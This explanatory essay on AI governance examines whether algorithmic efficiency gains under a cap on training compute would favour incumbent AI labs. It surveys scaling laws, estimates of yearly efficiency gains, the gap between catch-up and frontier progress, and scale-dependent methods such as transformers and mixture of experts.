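# Algorithmic Progress at a Fixed Training Budget and Whether It Favors Incumbent AI Labs

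## What a cap on training compute fixes and what it leaves free

A cap on training compute limits how much calculation a developer may use to train any one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Proposals for such caps rest on the observation that models trained with more calculation have mostly been more capable. Under a cap, developers could still find better ways to use the permitted amount. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes to it. It would become the main way to build a better model, and people who study AI policy disagree about whether it would favour the labs that are already ahead.

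*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them give a figure, with outright prohibitions starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. No binding cap of this kind appears to be in force, so the evidence about its effects comes from labs that train without one. The simplest version is a per-run cap, which limits the computation used to train each model but not how many models a lab trains or how many chips it owns.

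### Counting the compute in a training run

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the main phase of training, called pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the error slightly smaller. In post-training, which follows, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions, use tools or reason through problems.

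The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the total is approximately

C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A cap on training compute limits the product of N and D, but the developer still chooses how to split it between them.

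How to choose it is the business of scaling laws, empirical formulas that relate the size of a training run to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted loss as a power law in compute, so that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, trained over 400 models and fitted the form

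L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β.

L₀ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which training can't remove. The term in N is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the term in D is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Since 6ND must equal a fixed C, a larger model has to train on less text, and the loss is lowest when neither term dominates. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion as compute grows, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier advice was to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. With ten times the compute, that meant 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens.

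A compute cap C therefore determines the model's size and the amount of training data once the number of tokens per parameter, M, is chosen. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) derives N = √(C/6M) parameters and D = √(CM/6) tokens. Setting M to 20 gives the following sizes.

| Cap (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion |
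| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 18 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |

Developers no longer follow the 2022 ratio of training data to parameters. According to *Open-weight models*, a data page from the research institute Epoch AI, recent models with downloadable parameters had about 20 times more training data per parameter than that ratio prescribes. At a given compute cap, this makes a model about 4.5 times smaller than one that follows the ratio. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* explains that labs accept less efficient training to get smaller models, which are cheaper to run. The term "compute-optimal" covers only the cost of training, not the cost of running the model.

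### Efficiency when compute is equal

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, used the same training compute as Chinchilla, but it had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The runs differed in more than parameters and tokens, because the team also changed the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) and adjusted the mix of text. Still, the comparison is close to what a cap would produce, with two runs using the same compute and one using better methods.

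Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculated that the newer split of compute between model size and training text reaches a given loss with two to four times less compute at the scale of the largest models of the time. Factors like this are called compute-equivalent gains. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, described how to measure them. A researcher trains a model with compute C, measures its performance, then adds the improvement and measures again with C unchanged. The researcher then estimates C′, the compute the old method would need to match the improved result. The gain is C′/C.

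The size of a gain depends on what one measures. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times more compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues put Toolformer's gain on those tests above 20. Fine-tuning on human instructions gave GPT-3's successor, InstructGPT, a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many standard language tests. A gain can also depend on the size of the training run. Some methods, called scale-dependent, help more in larger runs, while scale-independent methods give the same gain at every size.

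Multiplying a run's FLOP by the gain of its methods and data, relative to some fixed older method, gives its effective compute:

E = A × C,

where A is the efficiency factor. The idea is some years old. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Growth in physical compute supplied a factor of 300,000, which leaves 25 for better algorithms. Ho and colleagues build the same quantity from the scaling law. They let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass, so that a model has an "effective" N and an "effective" D larger than the real ones, and the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Their version covers pre-training only.

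Now take a leader, a lab at the frontier with a large chip fleet and staff, and a follower, a lab behind it with less of both. Suppose that both train at the cap. Then

E(leader) / E(follower) = (A(leader) × C) / (A(follower) × C) = A(leader) / A(follower).

When both labs train at the cap, their compute is equal, and the leader's advantage in effective compute is its efficiency lead. For example, a leader with ten times the follower's training compute and three times its efficiency has thirty times the effective compute. If a cap limits both to the same compute, the lead falls to three times. If the follower can afford only a fifth of the cap, the leader still has five times the compute, and its lead in effective compute is fifteen times. Some methods' efficiency depends on scale, so the comparison has to use each lab's efficiency at the size of the cap, and a figure from small test runs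 may not carry over.

### What a per-run cap leaves free

Under a per-run cap, the leader keeps its other resources. It can do as many cap-sized training runs as its chips allow and release only the best model, and it can also use its chips for trials. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes where the rest of an AI company's research compute goes: experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text that models write), tests of ideas before a final run, and models that the company never releases. The cap doesn't limit this larger share and may even increase it, since chips that would have gone into a bigger run become available for experiments.

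The cap doesn't limit staff or data quality either. D is the number of training tokens, regardless of their quality, so two labs with the same N and D can end up with quite different models if one has cleaner or better-targeted text. Epoch AI argues that much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress may come from better data.

How much a cap limits post-training depends on how the rules count it. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used under 1% of the original training compute, while most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in that compute would. Counting such techniques towards the cap would hardly restrain them. But those figures date from 2023, before developers put large amounts of compute into training models to reason, and Epoch AI considers the public data on post-training compute too thin to show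 a trend. One treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for the post-training of existing models.

Inference compute, which is used when a model runs, can partly replace training compute, because a model can work longer on a problem or produce many answers and choose among them. MIRI estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times more inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). The substitution is limited, because models with more training still score higher at any inference budget. But a lab with many chips can use inference to exceed its capped model's usual performance on the problems it cares most about. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that the policy consequences depend on whether labs use the extra inference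 to serve customers or as part of a more complex training programme. In the second case, the leader's spare chips could help train its next model.

Other kinds of cap would close some of these gaps. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers limits on hardware capacity as well as on FLOP. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities.

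### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of who gains when training becomes cheaper. An investment of i dollars buys b operations, at a rate that depends on the price of hardware. Those operations yield performance p, at a rate that depends on algorithmic efficiency:

p = f_a(b), with b = f_h(i).

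Both functions improve over time, with two results. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance each year, including for the largest investor. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a hypothetical "Capability X" that no one can yet train. The large investor gets there first, a mid-sized company later, and an individual later still, by which time the large investor has moved well beyond it. Capabilities can therefore spread while the largest investor stays ahead. The lead shrinks only where performance reaches a ceiling, as in recognizing handwritten digits, where classifiers have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

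A per-run cap puts an upper limit on b, which removes one part of the leader's advantage, the ability to spend its extra money on a larger run. The access effect continues. As hardware becomes cheaper, more actors can afford a cap-sized run, and after that cheaper chips let them do more runs but not bigger ones. The performance effect also continues, but only through f_a. This is awkward for regulators because the performance available under a fixed threshold keeps rising, and *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that the threshold would have to come down over time.

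For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues first assume that all actors have equal access to efficiency improvements. If so, every lab at the cap would train equally good models, and the leading labs would lose their advantage. They then drop this assumption for reasons that matter more under a cap. Large investors can hire top researchers and often find advances first. They have also grown reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. In a footnote, Pilz and colleagues add that AI models able to do research would further benefit the labs that run the most of them.

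### A factor and a length of time

An efficiency lead can be a factor, as above, or it can be the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If R is the factor and the follower's efficiency multiplies by g each year, the time in years is

T = ln R / ln g.

The leader's efficiency advantage can shrink while the follower's delay grows. Suppose the leader is three times as efficient and the follower's efficiency triples every year, so the follower is one year behind. If the advantage falls to a factor of two but efficiency now grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the follower is about 1.7 years behind. With faster progress, the reverse can happen. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, an advantage that has widened from threefold to fourfold amounts to a delay of only about seven months.

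Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 points on its index of capabilities. The labs behind these models train with different amounts of compute, so neither number measures a lead in efficiency. The time gap matters to a government preparing for a dangerous capability to spread. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval between a leader's discovery and its wider reproduction the critical period. In trading or litigation, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the performance gap matters because even a small advantage can be worth a great deal.

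### Two expectations

Under a cap, the factor R grows if the leader's efficiency improves faster than the follower's and shrinks if it improves more slowly. The disagreement is about which would happen.

Some people expect the leading labs to pull away. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether labs with a tenth of the frontier's compute can compete, gives most of the arguments for this view, though it doesn't consider a cap. Labs with more chips can run more of the experiments needed to find better methods, and experiments already use most of the compute at AI labs. The richest labs also pay more for researchers, and many of the best-known advances, including large language models built on the transformer design and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Frontier labs can also run more of the best AI systems on their own research. *Is there "Secret Sauce"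 in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developer-specific technology accounts for up to a 61-fold difference in the compute needed for a given capability. The same study finds that this technology has done less to sustain a lead at the very top than to fit known capabilities into smaller, cheaper models. That advantage would matter more under a cap, because labs would compete on getting more out of a training run of fixed size.

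The other camp expects followers to catch up. The search for better algorithms may run into diminishing returns, so that the leader's extra experiments yield less and less. Fixing the size of training runs may also reduce algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that if a few scale-dependent methods produced much of the measured gain, the gain would have been far smaller had runs not grown. Methods also spread between labs. SemiAnalysis, a trade newsletter, finds on its own selection of benchmarks that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each new generation of closed models.

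Epoch AI's essay also supports this camp. Epoch AI judges that distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, probably makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller without closing it. At equal training compute, the final run would have no tenfold gap, and a several-fold saving might cover most of the remaining difference. But distillation can only copy what the leader has already built and lets others use, so a leader could prevent others from distilling its best models by keeping them to itself.

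## How fast training has become more efficient

How long a lead lasts under a cap depends partly on how quickly followers become more efficient. Published estimates of efficiency gains across the whole field range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, each with a wide margin of error. The estimates differ partly because the data are thin and partly because researchers have measured different things under the name "algorithmic progress".

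Every estimate uses the release date, training compute and performance of each model in a collection. Researchers use one of two methods. In the fixed-score method, they choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them on a graph of compute against date. If the first model to reach a score took 10²⁵ FLOP and another reached it a year later with 10²⁴, efficiency rose tenfold that year. In the statistical method, they fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and date, using all the models, and calculate how much extra compute would have improved performance as much as a year of better methods. The fixed-score method makes few assumptions but may rest on only five or six models. The statistical method uses far more models, but its accuracy depends on the equation.

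### Fitting an equation to many models

The usual starting point is a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who added yearly growth in "effective" model size and training text to the scaling law. They collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, about 230 of which had enough information to use, and compared how well each predicted the next token in three standard collections of text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement per year that most people round to three. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year. When they pooled the ten best versions, the median barely changed, but the interval widened to between 1.5 months (256-fold per year) and 17.6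 months.

From 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues advise caution about this figure because they did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

Extending the record to recent models is awkward because benchmarks wear out. Models reach the top score within a few years, sometimes within months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a single capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

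score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On the resulting scale the original GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

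C = k ln F + b.

The parameter k measures the benefit of more compute, and b reflects the quality of a model's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(Δb/k). The estimates of 0.168 for k and 0.297 for Δb give e^1.77, so a year's progress is equivalent to about 6 times as much compute.

The weak point of the estimate is k. Isolating the effect of compute required models that differed in compute but shared the same methods and data, and only three families qualified, all from Meta, with four models in each. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in k produce large differences in the estimated rate of progress. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× per year, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and 20× per year. The full range was 1× to 50× per year, where 1× means no progress.

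Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead measured progress by the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. They also measured the effect of compute within families of models that share their algorithms, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and estimated that training efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year.

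### Following the cheapest model at each score

The highest estimates come from the fixed-score method. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, writing for MIRI's technical governance team, took training compute figures from Epoch AI's database and performance scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. For score thresholds five points apart, he fitted a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model. At the median threshold, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. A mean weighted towards the thresholds he trusted most gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

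The estimated rate of improvement differs enormously between lines. At 30 points, the estimate is about 17-fold a year, based on five models released between December 2024 and September 2025. At 50 points, it is twofold a year, based on two models released about a month apart. At 45 points, it is 30,000-fold a year, but that line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. Scher notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, and that training methods had not improved tenfold in that week.

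Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors on the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove the result, and that in both cases the lab had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted mean fell to 44, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the figures were too high, but agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. Scher estimated that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall about 20-fold in the year after its release in September 2025, and Shah estimated about 13-fold.

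Scher also checked the trend against two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, and it took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, compared with 8.6 × 10²⁴ for the older model. That fits a rate of 60-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Inference therefore used up part of the compute saved in training.

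### Why catching up is faster

Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that some model has already reached. Progress at the frontier, meaning the improvement in the best model that a given amount of compute can produce, is harder to observe. Finding out how much better today's methods are at today's scale would require training a model of that size with the old methods, which labs seldom have a reason to do.

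Several things make catching up easier. Once a strong model exists, developers can distil smaller ones from it. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT model and took 3% of the compute. Researchers normally count only the compute used to train the small model, not its teacher, so the saving looks like better methods. Followers also know that the goal is reachable, and sometimes how to reach it. And the first lab to reach a level may have put speed ahead of saving compute.

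But distillation may not explain much of the gap between the estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, and adding them back lowered the rate only slightly, to about 5 times a year. Scher doubts that anyone can reliably separate distilled models from others, because developers rarely disclose whether they distilled a model. The choice of method seems to matter more. When Ho, Denain and colleagues applied a fixed-score method to their own data, the median was 10 times a year, and rates for individual capability levels ranged from 2 to 400.

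Under a cap, a leader that trains at the limit has no stronger model to copy, so the best capped model would improve at the frontier rate. The Rosetta Stone fit implies that with compute held constant, better methods and data alone would have added about 0.3 capability units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half the actual pace of 0.55. But if governments set the cap below the size of runs that labs have already completed, those larger models could serve as teachers, and capped models would improve at roughly the catch-up rate until they caught up.

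The catch-up rate matters more to the follower, and to a regulator who wants to keep a particular capability out of reach. *The Closing Window*, which argues that compute thresholds must fall over time, cites the full range of 3 to 60 times a year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. After two years it would take about 10²⁴ at the low rate and less than 3 × 10²¹ at the high rate. The one-year delay in the earlier example, where the follower's efficiency tripled annually, would likewise shrink to about four and a half months at Scher's best guess of 20-fold a year. That faster rate assumes the follower can learn from the leader's model.

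### Labs that differ on the same date

The equation in the 2024 paper treats the quality of methods as a function of the date alone, which implies that all labs have equally good algorithms and data in any given month. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that this is false and that the error may not average out, because labs decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are.

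The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version where loss depends only on the amount of text D:

ln L = constant − β ln D − β_year × (year).

The rate of progress is β_year/β, so an estimate of β that is too low makes progress look too fast. This could happen if labs with better methods use less text because they can produce the leading model without more. The largest datasets would then belong to labs with worse methods, and extra text would appear to help less than it does. If instead the labs with the most text also have the best methods, the estimate of β is too high and progress is understated. Whitfill does not claim to know which is true.

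Whitfill's one piece of evidence is that β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the algorithms stay fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Taken at face value, this would mean they had overstated the exponential growth rate by a factor of nine. Threefold progress a year is an exponential rate of 1.10, and a ninth of that is 0.12, or about 13% a year. At that rate, followers would need years to close even a modest gap. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill also simulated data with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when better methods went with more text and 93% when they went with less, though these figures depend on how much he assumed labs to differ.

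Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone paper, accepted the point in a 2026 survey of the evidence for Epoch AI, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that progress of several times a year is likely. He argues that different approaches all allow for rapid rates and that single comparisons support them. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, which implies efficiency gains of 2 to 5 times a year.

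Agreement between approaches is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on models labs chose to build, and Whitfill's objection applies to almost any such estimate. The Meta families partly answer the objection, since models within a family use the same methods and k can't absorb differences between labs. They also allow a rough test. When Ho, Denain and colleagues regressed capability on compute and date together, without using the families, they got 20 times a year, which implies a k of about 0.12. The families gave a k of 0.168 and 6 times a year. This is the pattern Whitfill described, in which too little progress is attributed to compute and too much to the passage of time, but here the correction lowers the logarithmic growth rate by about 40%, far short of a factor of nine. The comparison can't settle the matter, because it rests on twelve models from one company.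 Whitfill's own estimate with Snodin and Becker, which came out three months after his note, was close to the original threefold.

### Tuned scores and uncounted compute

Developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark without making it much more useful, and an estimate based on benchmark scores would count the higher score as an efficiency gain. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading labs publish their results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test would miss a lab that trained for a whole type of task. The fixed-score method is also more vulnerable to this problem than the average difference suggests, because it uses the model with the least training compute at each score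 level, so a single small model tuned to the tests can set the trend.

The compute figures also mostly cover only pre-training, while benchmark scores include the gains from post-training. The estimates therefore count some gains from unrecorded compute as gains from better methods. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth of the pre-training compute for most of his models, though not for Grok 4. Ho considers the omission more serious now that reasoning training is so central to leading models. The 2024 paper avoids the mismatch by measuring only next-token prediction, but this leaves out post-training gains altogether. Those gains could be large, since Ho's survey lists a gain of roughly tenfold from early reasoning models on tests of science and mathematics.

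Taking all this into account, Ho tentatively estimates that training becomes about 10 times more efficient each year, including post-training compute, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual rate would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts that changes in architecture and algorithms could explain a gain that large, which is partly why he attributes most of it to better data and scale-dependent methods.

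| Estimate | Evidence | Method | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | About 230 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | Statistical | 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main estimate | 38 benchmarks, slope from 12 Meta models | Statistical | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same, compute and date together | 38 benchmarks | Statistical | 20× | 7–40× |
| The same, by capability level | 38 benchmarks | Fixed-score | 10× | 2–400× |
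| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of task completed | Statistical | 3.5× | 2–40× |
| Scher, median and weighted mean | Ten-benchmark index, 2023–2025 | Fixed-score | 16× and 60× | – |
| Scher, overall view of catch-up | His results and earlier work | Judgement | 20× | 2–200× |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | All of the above | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× |

Some of the intervals are statistical confidence intervals, some show the spread between results, and the last two are personal 80% ranges.

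### Measured while runs were growing

All these figures come from years in which labs kept training larger models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest runs grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, doubling roughly every six months. Because runs grew while methods improved, it is hard to say how much each contributed, and nobody has observed the rate of progress at a fixed run size. That rate could be lower if much of the gain came from methods that depend on scale, as the small-scale experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest. The compute available for experiments was growing too. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments produce better algorithms, and in their model efficiency eventually grows in proportion to the growth of experiment compute. Experiment compute could still grow under a cap on the size of each run,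 but a wider slowdown in spending on chips would limit it.

The closest evidence on progress under a compute cap is a side analysis in the Rosetta Stone paper. Ho, Denain and colleagues grouped models whose training compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference amount, and tracked the best model in each group over time. Capability at a fixed budget rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year, ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 across groups. But most of these models came out after other labs had moved on to larger runs, and their developers could learn from what those runs produced, which would not be possible under a cap that everyone obeyed.

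## Whether efficiency gains continue when runs stop growing

Some methods save more compute the larger the run. If labs adopt such a method and then train bigger models, its measured gain keeps rising without any further invention, and stops rising when runs stop growing. The effect of a cap on run size therefore depends on how much of the past decade's improvement came this way.

### Gains that grow with the run

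*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, expresses the compute-equivalent gain as a function of run size, f(C). A run of C FLOP with the old method performs as well as a run of C/f(C) FLOP with the new one, so if f(C) is 5, the new method needs a fifth of the compute. For a scale-independent method, f(C) is the same at every run size.

Whether f(C) grows depends on the slopes of two scaling curves. Their main example compares two designs of language model. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design until about 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, compares each token directly with the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both designs and fitted the part of the loss that training can remove with

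L − L₀ = a/C^α.

The LSTMs gave a = 39.7 and α = 0.067, and the transformers gave a = 86.2 and α = 0.093. The transformer has the larger α, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200.

Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The formula gives a gain of about 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 26 at 10¹⁸ and 50 at 10¹⁹.

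If a lab switched to transformers at 10¹⁶ FLOP, then made its runs ten times larger each year for three years and changed nothing else, a researcher comparing its models with LSTMs would record efficiency nearly doubling every year. If the lab instead kept its runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the researcher would record one gain, from the switch, and none afterward.

Whether efficiency appears to improve can therefore depend on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. If the runs grow at the historical rate of about fourfold a year, the models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so their measured efficiency does not improve.

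If the advantage of a leader's secret method grew with scale as the transformer's did, a cap a thousand times lower would cut the method's value roughly sevenfold, but a method equally useful at every size would keep its value.

### Rebuilding a decade of progress from experiments

Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over about a decade. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for it by testing the innovations themselves. They started with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model and keep the rest the same. Using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss. Moving a normalisation step (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) to an earlier point in each layer cut compute the most, by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser cut it by a factor of 1.67, a newer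 way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

The combined gain from several improvements was smaller than the product of their separate gains. That product implies that the modern transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. For four improvements made to the transformer after 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that components work best with others of their own generation, so that removing one from a modern model does more damage than its absence did in an older one. Unpublished improvements may combine in the same way, so a lab that knows five of them, each of which would multiply efficiency by 1.5 on its own, probably has a lead of less than 1.5⁵, or 7.6.

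In experiments with LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loose target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The scaling curves of a modern transformer and one without the post-2017 improvements had almost the same slope, so the benefit of those improvements appears not to depend on scale. The choice of optimiser also had little effect on the slope.

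The other scale-dependent change in their account is the 2022 correction that devoted more of the compute to training text. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for its value from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. By this formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. The correction is public, so every lab would already have it when a cap began.

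For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, they extrapolate a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from the correction. Scale-independent changes contribute another factor of 2.6, most of it from a factor of 2 that they took from other studies of mixture of experts. The product is about 3,360, a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000. Because the gains multiply, they compare their logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

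At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues review improve efficiency only about 20-fold. That is about 1.3-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.1-fold a year for developers whose runs kept growing. The researchers conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers more than small ones. A per-run cap would end that particular advantage, because every lab training at the cap with the same methods would get the same efficiency gain.

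The estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude from tiny models. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and by the 6ND rule the largest transformer used around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. With the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would be 485 if the gap between the slopes were 25% smaller and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues measured only next-token prediction, and they didn't vary the data or test any post-training. The direction of the result is much more reliable than the number, because the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in all their sensitivity tests.

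The estimate of the scale-dependent share could even be too low. Forethought points to two studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts grows with the size of the training run. The advantage is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold advantage. Forethought's notes also quote a total gain of 21,400-fold, and of 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, but these figures come from an earlier version of the MIT paper that extrapolated to 2025.

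### Improvements that look bad in small tests

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish compute-dependent advances, which bring most of their benefit in large runs, from compute-independent ones, which help at every size. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, both of which they class as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent improvements, layer normalisation and the newer encoding of word order, gave about 1.7 each.

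One experiment tested the distinction by training models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for the same number of steps. Two compute-dependent changes to attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens, multiplied the smaller model's efficiency by 0.67 and 0.52, making it less efficient. In the larger model the multipliers were 0.93 and 0.96, which were still losses. Three compute-independent methods together multiplied efficiency by 3.48 in the smaller model and 1.80 in the larger.

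Sanderson and colleagues take these results as support for their classification, but the last pair of numbers fits it poorly. The gain halved when the model doubled in size, so it was not independent of scale. If the decline continued, these methods would help little in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, but two model sizes are too few to tell whether it would. The training was also short, at 50,000 steps compared with about 600,000 for a full run of the original model.

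They conclude that policies limiting hardware would slow progress without stopping it, because compute-independent advances would continue to accumulate. Josephson, a co-author of the study, gives a starker estimate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), guessing that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain so far.

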